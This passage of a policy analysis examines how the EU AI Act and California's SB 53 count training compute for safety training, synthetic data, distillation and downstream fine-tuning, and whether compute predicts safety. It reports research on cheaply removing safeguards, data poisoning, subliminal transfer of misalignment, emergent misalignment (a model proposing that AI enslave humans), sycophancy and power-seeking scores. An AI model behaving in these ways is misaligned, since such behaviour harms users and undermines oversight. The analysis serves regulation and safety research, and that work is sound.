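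The two-sentence definition in California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It has no rule on synthetic data, merging, distillation or margins of error. Training a model on refusals clearly counts, but using another model to write those refusals arguably doesn't. California also counts integer operations, whereas the EU counts floating-point operations, treating every precision equally.

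### Training meant only for safety

Compute used to teach a model to refuse requests probably counts toward the 10^25 threshold. The article that sets the threshold refers to the computation used for training, whatever its purpose, and the Commission tells providers to count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, with no exception for safety. A provider could argue that recital 111 doesn't cover refusal training because such training isn't "intended to enhance" the model's capabilities, but the argument is weak. Recital 111 only gives examples of what the total includes, and a recital can't narrow an article. A provider who left out safety training would be relying on the Court of Justice to disagree with the Commission.

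There is also a practical reason to count safety work. Erben and colleagues warn against excluding safety-oriented techniques because they are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capability, and some do both. Such techniques can need little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that preference training for Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's version of Llama 3 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. This step raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Developers use the same method to teach refusals, often in the same run, so no one could say which operations were for safety.

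An exemption would also encourage companies to relabel their work. Training a model to reason carefully about whether a request is harmful probably makes it better at reasoning about other things, and a company close to the threshold would have a motive to call all of that training safety work.

The argument against counting safety training is that companies shouldn't face heavier regulation for making their models safer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for compute accounting, whose aims include avoiding such disincentives and reducing opportunities to game the rules. Exempting safety training would reduce the disincentive but make the rules easier to game. Since most safety training takes a small share of total training compute, the disincentive is usually slight, and counting all training seems the better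 choice.

The synthetic data rule creates a more awkward disincentive. A developer can exclude the compute used to generate harmless rephrased pages by publishing them, but publishing prompts that get past a model's refusals would be irresponsible. If the developer uses a model to generate such prompts only as a test, that compute is diagnostic and doesn't count. Once the developer also uses the prompts for adversarial training and keeps them private, the compute that generated them probably does count, because the process is no longer purely diagnostic.

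Neither the EU nor California counts compute used for safety when the finished model answers users. SafeBeam, the decoding method that gave Maini and colleagues their lowest attack success rate, uses extra compute for every answer but adds nothing to the training total.

### Three worked examples

The Commission has not ruled on any of the following cases. The figures come from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, and the legal conclusions are one reading of the Commission's rules.

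Take the four models that Sam and colleagues trained with different start times. Each had 1.7 billion parameters and saw 600 billion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^11) ≈ 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP

All four come to about one-sixteenth of the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Estimating from the hardware gives the same result if the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed.

The cumulative count could differ slightly among the four models. If a provider generated the synthetic text itself and kept it private, the compute used to generate it would count, and introducing the text earlier would require more of it. This difference would come from the amount of text, so two developers who generated the same amount would have the same total even if they introduced it at different times.

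The compute for writing the text can be substantial in a small project. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to rephrase web pages, producing just over 100 billion tokens. Generating text takes only the forward calculation, about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 26% of the compute for one of the 600-billion-token runs. The estimate is low because it omits the compute the rephrasing model uses to read the original pages. If those pages were as long as the new versions, adding it would roughly double the total. Under the cumulative count, a provider includes this compute only if the rephrased pages stay private.

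The share shrinks quickly as models get larger. The table shows the share if the developer rephrases the same 100 billion tokens for every model, and if rephrased text always makes up a sixth of the training data, as 100 billion tokens would in a run of 600 billion. In both cases the 8-billion-parameter model does the rewriting, and the figures leave out the compute used to read the originals.

| Model trained | Training compute | Rephrasing 100 billion tokens | Rephrasing a sixth of the data |
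|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 6.1 × 10^21 | 26% | 26% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10^22 | 7% | 6.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.06 × 10^24 | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| 100 billion parameters, 16.7 trillion tokens | 10^25 | 0.016% | 0.44% |

The last column follows from a simple ratio. If a fraction f of the training tokens is rephrased by a model with R parameters, the cost relative to training is:

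(2 × R × f × D) / (6 × P × D) = f × R / (3 × P)

The number of tokens cancels out, so the percentage added depends on the size of the rephrasing model relative to the model in training. If the two were the same size, rephrasing would add about 5.6%, well within the 30% margin. So at the scale the law addresses, whether the developer publishes the data will rarely change which side of the threshold a model falls on.

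Extra training matters more when a model is already close to the threshold. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it complies with too many harmful requests. The developer continues training on safety data equal to 30% of the original token count. The total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law now presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

A second developer with the same problem abandons its model and trains a new one from scratch, replacing part of the original data with safety data and keeping the number of tokens the same. It has now used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more than the first developer. Yet its legal total is arguably still 8 × 10^24, because only what its staff learned carried over from the abandoned run. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final run and ignoring discarded branches.

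The European Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data, but doesn't mention a full-scale run that the developer meant to release. A regulator might object that such a run was more than exploratory. The case for excluding it would also depend on whether the developer really discarded the model. If the new run started from the old weights, all the compute used to produce those weights would count. If the old model generated some of the new training data and the developer kept that data private, the compute used to generate it would count too.

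The difference is partly justified, since the first developer's model has trained on more data and may be more capable. But the rule favours restarting over continuing even when the two models end up equally capable. This will seldom matter, because adding 30% more tokens takes a model over the threshold only if it has already used about 77% of the permitted compute. The late additions that Tice and colleagues tested were under 1% of their training data, which would take a model over the threshold only if it were almost there already.

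Filtering can lower the count. O'Brien and colleagues' text search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. If a developer removed 8% of the tokens from a run planned at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP without replacing them, the run would use about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would fall below the threshold because it trained on less text, so removing any other 8% of the tokens would have the same effect.

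### What a distilled model inherits

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the parent. The student is usually smaller and can reach a level of performance that would have taken much more compute without the parent. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation as a possible legal loophole in compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning, expanding an existing model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers.

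Suppose the parent has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion that the parent generated and the developer keeps private.

| Compute | FLOP | In the student's cumulative count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating text with the parent | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
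| Training the parent | 4 × 10^25 | No |

The student's legal total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer had instead made the small model by cutting down the parent and continuing to train what remained, the parent's 4 × 10^25 FLOP would count because the small model would have started from the parent's weights. That would put it far above the threshold, even though the two methods could produce models of similar ability.

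The exclusion has a practical basis. A company that trains on another company's outputs often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the parent model. Even if it did, Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of that compute to attribute to the student model.

Other rules may partly close this gap when one company makes both models. The European Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. It also counts a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, so a student model distilled from the provider's own systemic-risk model might also be classified as a systemic-risk model.

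A company also can't necessarily avoid the rules by keeping the parent to itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others. Using the parent to make a student for sale could qualify, though the Commission doesn't give this example. The gap is therefore clearest when different companies develop the parent and the student. Even then, a student whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models meets the legal definition of high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the threshold wouldn't trigger a notification, so the regulator would have to find this out another way.

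A student model can pick up its parent's behaviour as well as its skills, sometimes from text that seems unrelated to that behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a parent model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

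The team then repeated the experiment with a parent that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, so a filter for harmful content would have found nothing left to remove. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal parents.

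Traits generally passed on in this way only when the parent and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that if two models share their starting parameters, a small enough training step on the parent's outputs moves the student towards the parent, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

Under this condition, leaving the parent's training out of the count is not the main problem with subliminal learning. The student's total already includes the base model's compute, because the student starts from the same base weights as the parent. The count omits only the fine-tuning that gave the parent its trait, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. Adding it would barely change the figure, and no one could tell from the new figure whether the parent was misaligned.

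Hidden transmission was unlikely when Maini and colleagues had a Llama model rephrase pages, because they used the pages to pretrain a different model from scratch. A company that fine-tunes a base model on refusals written by another version of the same model has more reason to check how that version behaves.

### Can safety work change a model's legal class?

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the European Commission. It has the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most direct way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better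 chance than one whose model used 10^26.

The Commission distinguishes evidence about a model's capability from measures that reduce its risk. Providers should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if they haven't trained the model yet. The Commission also strongly advises them to include other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and "data curation and processing techniques". But it won't exclude a model because of existing or planned mitigations. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the provider can use the mitigations to meet its duty to reduce those risks.

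Refusals, tagging and output filters fall on the mitigation side, because they are meant to change what a model does with its capabilities. Filtering training data could fall on either side. It is a form of data curation and can leave a model without certain knowledge, but the EU's Code of Practice also lists it as a safety mitigation.

The treatment of filtering most plausibly depends on what the provider uses it to prove. A provider could cite its filter to explain why the model scores poorly on capability tests, and the Commission should consider that evidence. The Commission would probably reject the claim that a highly capable model is safe because its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. A provider might reply that missing knowledge, unlike an external safeguard, is a characteristic of the model itself, an argument the guidelines don't address.

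Even if the Commission accepted filtering as evidence, it would rarely be enough to show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the test isn't limited to dangerous subjects. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues', which hardly affected general ability, could leave a model equal to the leading ones at programming or persuasion, and biology is only one of the systemic risks that the EU rules cover. A more precise filter helps the provider's case less because it leaves more of the model's other abilities intact.

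A broader restriction on the training data might succeed. For example, a provider that spent 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training a model almost entirely on legal documents could show that the model falls well behind general chatbots on most tasks. The provider would be relying on the model's narrowness, whether or not it chose the data for safety reasons.

The argument is harder to make because providers usually notify the Commission when pretraining has barely begun. They can describe a filter but can't yet measure its effect on the full model, so they would have to train smaller models with and without the filter and extrapolate. The provider must also comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its challenge to the presumption. If the Commission itself designated the model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, the provider must wait at least six months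 before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

California has no equivalent procedure, so a model above SB 53's threshold is a frontier model regardless of how its developer filtered the data or how poorly it performs.

In the EU, a successful challenge ends the systemic-risk duties on the day the Commission informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that won because its model had little knowledge of subjects other than law would probably have to notify the Commission again before fine-tuning the model on medicine, chemistry and computer code.

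## What happens when someone else modifies the model?

When a provider fine-tunes its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model and the provider stays responsible for it. A downstream modifier changes a model independently of the original provider, for example by downloading it and training it further. The AI Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes responsible for the result, so the European Commission proposed a rule in its July 2025 guidelines.

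### The one-third rule

The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If it does, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission compares this to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

The test uses compute as its indicative criterion. A downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is measured by the cumulative count if the original is a systemic-risk model, and by the narrower count otherwise.

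Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the usual formula reduces to a ratio of tokens. If D is the number of tokens in the original training and d the number in the modification:

(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

A modifier therefore crosses the threshold when the new data exceeds a third of the original data. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It wanted to treat models equally regardless of size and avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

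The rule doesn't treat all models equally, though, because some have trained on much more data than others. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens took 10^25 FLOP to train, and its modifier crosses the threshold after about 5.6 trillion new tokens. A model with 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens took the same compute, but its modifier crosses the threshold after 1.9 trillion new tokens.

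Modifiers may not know how much compute the original provider used. In its FAQ, the European Commission lists computational resources among the information that providers must document for the authorities, but not among the information they give to companies building on the model. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

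- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose AI model

These figures are usually stricter than the normal rule. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the normal threshold is a third of that, or 10^26 FLOP. The threshold for a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute is 30 times lower.

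The European Commission gives three reasons why a modification using more than one-third of the original model's training compute is likely to matter. Authorities and companies building on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright and to the public summary of training content. And if the original was a systemic-risk model, its provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

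A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including the new training data. The copyright policy and public summary are also limited to that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to rise as modifiers use more compute.

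Even a large modification can fall just short of the one-third criterion. In the earlier example, a provider trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then used another 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, which brought the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. If an unrelated company did the reinforcement learning instead, it would use at most 31% of the original compute, so it wouldn't meet the criterion. Its work also wouldn't count as part of the original provider's lifecycle. The total compute would be the same, but possibly no one would have to notify the Commission.

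If the unrelated company had used slightly more than a third of the original compute, it would have become the provider. Because it started from the original weights, the original compute would then probably count towards its total too, which would put the model above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't address this case directly.

It can also be unclear who the modifier is. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be important. A company that hosts the fine-tuning might therefore remain responsible for what its customers produce.

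### California's fixed line, and its successor

The California Legislature took a different approach in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a predecessor of SB 53. As passed that August, the bill applied to "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

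An earlier draft seems to have used a relative threshold, as the EU now does. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi discusses a requirement for developers to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had crossed it. He paraphrases this as telling them the original compute "so we can divide by four".

The fixed figure was 30% of the compute for the smallest covered model, and a smaller share for larger ones. The original developer stayed responsible for many copies that others modified using less compute than this. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol describing how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. The developer also had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model, or a derivative, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

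The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much further training. It cited OpenAI's claim that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour, and put that at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked specifications that the committee thought might be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's amendments would have let a state body adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, when there might be better evidence of how much compute it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

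The threshold never took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53's definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, set no separate threshold for fine-tuned models. The law counts compute used for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, but that doesn't settle whether a developer who modifies a model must count the compute someone else used to train it.

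SB 53 probably counts only a modifier's own compute, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". On this reading, a small fine-tuner has no duties under the law. If the original model's training compute also counted, anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a few pages of text could become a frontier developer.

The natural reading also creates a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, enough for a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself, so the model might have no frontier developer.

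The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the developer released the weights under a licence that permits changes, most modifications would be authorised, so this provision would not cover them.

### How little training can change a model

Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP:

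6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18

That is less than a millionth of 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, the compute would cost about $4, whereas a third of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2.3 million.

People who can train a model can often remove its safeguards at very low cost, as Qi and colleagues did with ten examples. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out of pretraining is much harder, but the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues still used only about 1/600 of the data needed to reach the EU's compute threshold. Outsiders can also improve a model with small modifications, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its preference training of Tülu 405B.

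A modifier may also make a model less safe without intending to. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, AI or harming people. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

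The team ran several controls to find out what caused the change. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind the answer seems to matter. The number of different examples also mattered. Models trained on only 500 became less misaligned than models trained on more, even with the same number of training steps.

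This differs from removing refusals. The models trained on insecure code refused harmful requests more often than models deliberately trained to comply with them, so a modifier who checked only whether the model still refused could miss the problem.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 500 million parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect after both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It also found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples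 could largely restore its earlier behaviour.

The replications make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is a quirk of one model or dataset. It is less clear how much it raises the risk of serious harm. The original questions were chosen because they produced striking answers, and the rate of misaligned answers was lower on a broader set. OpenAI fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, and misalignment appeared once a substantial share was incorrect. A company whose data contains only occasional bad examples may therefore be less likely to cause misalignment.

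### Adding safety data and removing safeguards

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumably a systemic-risk model, and the one-third threshold for modifiers is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows modifications of different sizes to this model. Its figure of 500 tokens per insecure-code example is a rough guess.

| Modification | New tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
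|---|---|---|---|
| Point at which behaviour may begin to change | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1/100,000,000 |
| 6,000 insecure-code examples | 3 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | about 1/6,700,000 |
| Small fine-tuning run that weakens safeguards | 10 million | 6 × 10^18 | 1/2,000,000 |
| Data from O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack | 305 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | about 1/66,000 |
| Safety data worth 40% of the original tokens | 8 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 40% |

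The company that adds safety data meets the indicative criterion, but someone who weakens the safeguards with 10 million tokens doesn't. If the company releases the modified model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. It may contest the classification, but not on the grounds that the added data makes the model safer.

The treatment of the first company is easier to defend than it looks, because training on 8 trillion tokens could change a model's capabilities as well as its behaviour, whatever the purpose of the data. That gives regulators good reason to want documentation and tests. The case is also unusual, since the compute alone would cost about $3.4 million. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could stop at 6.6 trillion tokens, or do the work on behalf of the original provider, who would then remain responsible. The criterion's failure to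 cover the small run is a more serious problem.

### The case for a high line

A defender of the rule could reply that the one-third threshold is only indicative. A significant change in systemic risk is enough to meet the underlying test, and removing the safeguards from a highly capable model could plausibly cause one. The Commission could therefore treat whoever removed them as a provider, even if the training run used very little compute.

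But the guidelines give modifiers little warning of this. The European Commission explicitly allows exceptions both above and below the 10^23 line, but it gives no example of a modification below one-third that would make someone a provider. In its FAQ, the Commission describes the rule more rigidly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than one-third. A company that fine-tunes a model with far less compute could reasonably conclude that it has no duties. Since it wouldn't notify anyone, the AI Office would have to discover the modification some other way.

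Another reply is that the original provider should deal with small modifications. The Commission argues that a provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the provider should consider smaller ones. The Code of Practice's robustness requirement also covers fine-tuning. This puts the responsibility on the company that can still filter the pretraining data or withhold the weights.

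This is the strongest defence of the rule, but it applies only to systemic-risk models. A provider that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP can release it for download without any duty under the AI Act to assess how easily others could remove the model's safeguards. Even providers with that duty can test for deliberate tampering more easily than for accidental effects like emergent misalignment, which depend on data the provider has never seen.

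A lower threshold would also burden the companies, universities and hobbyists who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, such as handling legal documents, answering customers or writing in a particular language. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10^18 FLOP, it would cover the 10-million-token run that weakens safeguards, along with thousands of harmless runs of the same size. The European Commission says it set the threshold high so that most people who adapt models could avoid these obligations.

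A lower compute threshold would also fail to cover many of the people most likely to cause harm. The AI Act's duties apply to those who place a model on the market, which normally means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the result for private use is not a provider under this definition, no matter how much compute the modification used.

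## Does training compute predict how safe a model is?

Fine-tuning a large model on 10 million tokens can weaken its refusals while adding less than a millionth to its training compute, so training compute can't be a precise measure of safety. It could still be useful to regulators if it distinguishes the models capable of serious harm. The evidence on whether compute predicts capability differs from the evidence on whether it predicts safety.

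### How well compute predicts capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely compute and capability are linked before turning to safety. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. That score accounted for 78% of the variation in test scores among base models and 71% among chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

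The base models' rankings by capability and by training compute had a Spearman correlation of 96.5%. A correlation of 100% means two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was similarly strong for chat models.

That correlation makes a regulator's problem look easier than it is. The models ranged from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters, and over such a range almost any measure of size will put them in roughly the right order. Similarly, height predicts age well among children between 2 and 16, but not among 15- and 16-year-olds. A legal threshold has to separate models whose compute differs by perhaps a factor of two, and the developer's methods may matter more than compute over that narrower range.

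Methods have improved quickly. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) shows that the best daily score on a public leaderboard by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, instruction tuning, learning from the outputs of larger models, and other techniques that need little extra training compute. Some small models easily beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters.

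These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they compare parameter counts. A model with a twentieth of the parameters and five times as many training tokens uses a quarter of the compute, not a twentieth. Still, if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. If that compute halved each year, to take an illustrative rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

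Reinforcement learning has also changed the relationship between training compute and capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after using reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. It performed much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many leading models in those subjects, and within months o3-mini matched the full o1. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether o1-mini exceeded the EU's lower threshold.

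The EU counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pretraining, even if it adds more capability. Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, doesn't count. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and having software pick the best. Hooker adds that users can give a model new information without training it, by putting whole books into a prompt or connecting the model to a search system. O'Brien and colleagues saw a small example of this when their filtered models answered questions about sensitive biology after reading an abstract.

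It is uncertain how much training compute can be replaced by extra compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model that answers in one pass might need 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability that another model could reach with only 10^24, by using much more compute per answer. The EU would then presume that the first model poses systemic risk, while the second would be at a tenth of the threshold. Ansari gives no measurements for this example, so it illustrates how a threshold could fail without showing how often that happens. Heavy inference is also expensive, which limits how many people can use a small model this way.

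When GPT-4 was still a leading model, the news site Transformer published a defence of thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* conceded that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is no longer a safe rule, because the research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and generally less capable model. One pair of models doesn't disprove the correlation, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover both, but the pair does show that a leading model can be more capable than another that used more training compute.

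Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best indicator available before a model is released, because the alternatives are harder to measure or come too late. On current evidence, compute separates small models from very large ones well but is unreliable for ranking models of similar size.

### Which safety scores rise with compute

Ren and colleagues were mainly interested in safety tests. They suspected that some mostly measure general capability. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

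To check, they compared chat models' scores on each safety test with their capability scores, and with training compute for the 21 models that had usable estimates of it. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A positive correlation in the table therefore means that models with more compute or capability tended to do better on safety.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with compute | Correlation with capability |
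|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 83% | 81% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 80% | 79% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 34% | 33% |
| Resists character strings found by GCG | HarmBench | −9% | −28% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −15% | −31% |
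| Resists jailbreaks written by another model | HarmBench | −23% | −43% |
| Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | WMDP | −91% | −88% |

The tests on which scores rise with compute mostly measure knowledge or skill. A model needs to understand moral norms to do well on ETHICS, and it needs accurate information to do well on TruthfulQA, but neither ability guarantees good behaviour. Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern on two tests of how models tend to behave. Larger models flattered users more, and more capable models behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records power-seeking and harmful choices.

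The jailbreak results are the most relevant to the pretraining experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, which also measured how often models comply with harmful requests. Compute barely predicts the jailbreak results. With 21 models, a correlation between roughly −43% and 43% is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and all three correlations are well inside that range. A developer's choice of safety training probably matters much more for these tests than the size of the model.

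By contrast, the chat models' ranking by training compute nearly matches their ranking by knowledge related to biological weapons, and the correlations for chemistry and cybersecurity are almost as strong. This supports using compute to identify models that could help someone do serious damage. It also means that more compute normally makes a model less safe in this respect unless the developer intervenes.

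The correlation between compute and dangerous knowledge reflects how developers usually train models, and a developer can train differently, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology filter. Most of the models that Ren and colleagues compared were probably trained on broadly similar text without such a filter. If most of the largest developers began filtering but smaller ones did not, the correlation would weaken, and a smaller model could have more dangerous knowledge than a larger one.

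Even a single safety property can appear to rise with scale or not, depending on how researchers measure it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives answers with confidence c, and a share p of those answers is correct. One common measure, the Brier score, is then the sum of two averages over all levels of confidence:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

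Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks when the model gets nearly everything right, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure based on the first part alone. A company could choose to use the Brier score and report that its larger model was safer.

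The study is from 2024, before reasoning models arrived and before companies made later changes to their safety training. Most of the models in its sample were open, while the few models that Heim and Koessler listed that July as thought to exceed 10^25 FLOP were all closed systems such as GPT-4. The correlations therefore mainly describe models below the EU threshold. The distinction between knowledge and behaviour is likely to remain valid longer than the individual percentages.

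### Are larger models easier to corrupt?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. This is evidence against the idea that larger models are harder to corrupt because harmful documents form a smaller share of their training data. Size could even make corruption easier, for a reason Hooker describes. Small models already learn common patterns well, so much of the benefit of a larger model comes from learning rare ones. A few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens are a rare pattern, and a larger model might learn it more readily.

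Hooker didn't test poisoning, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that size made little difference to how vulnerable models were to it. The evidence on ordinary bad data is more direct. Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorised more rare items from their training data, which can expose private information. These effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. So developers can't rely on scale to offset carelessly chosen data, which can cause problems in small models too.

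Greater capability also reduces some risks. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes in ordinary use and may resist some attacks better. Heim and Koessler weighed these benefits against the greater damage a capable model can do when it fails or someone misuses it. They concluded that the data were too poor to tell which effect was larger.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds doesn't depend on compute measuring safety. They compare a compute threshold to the first stage of a US environmental assessment, where regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. If it does, the regulators study the actual danger. Exceeding the set concentration doesn't prove that the site is harmful or determine how to clean it up.

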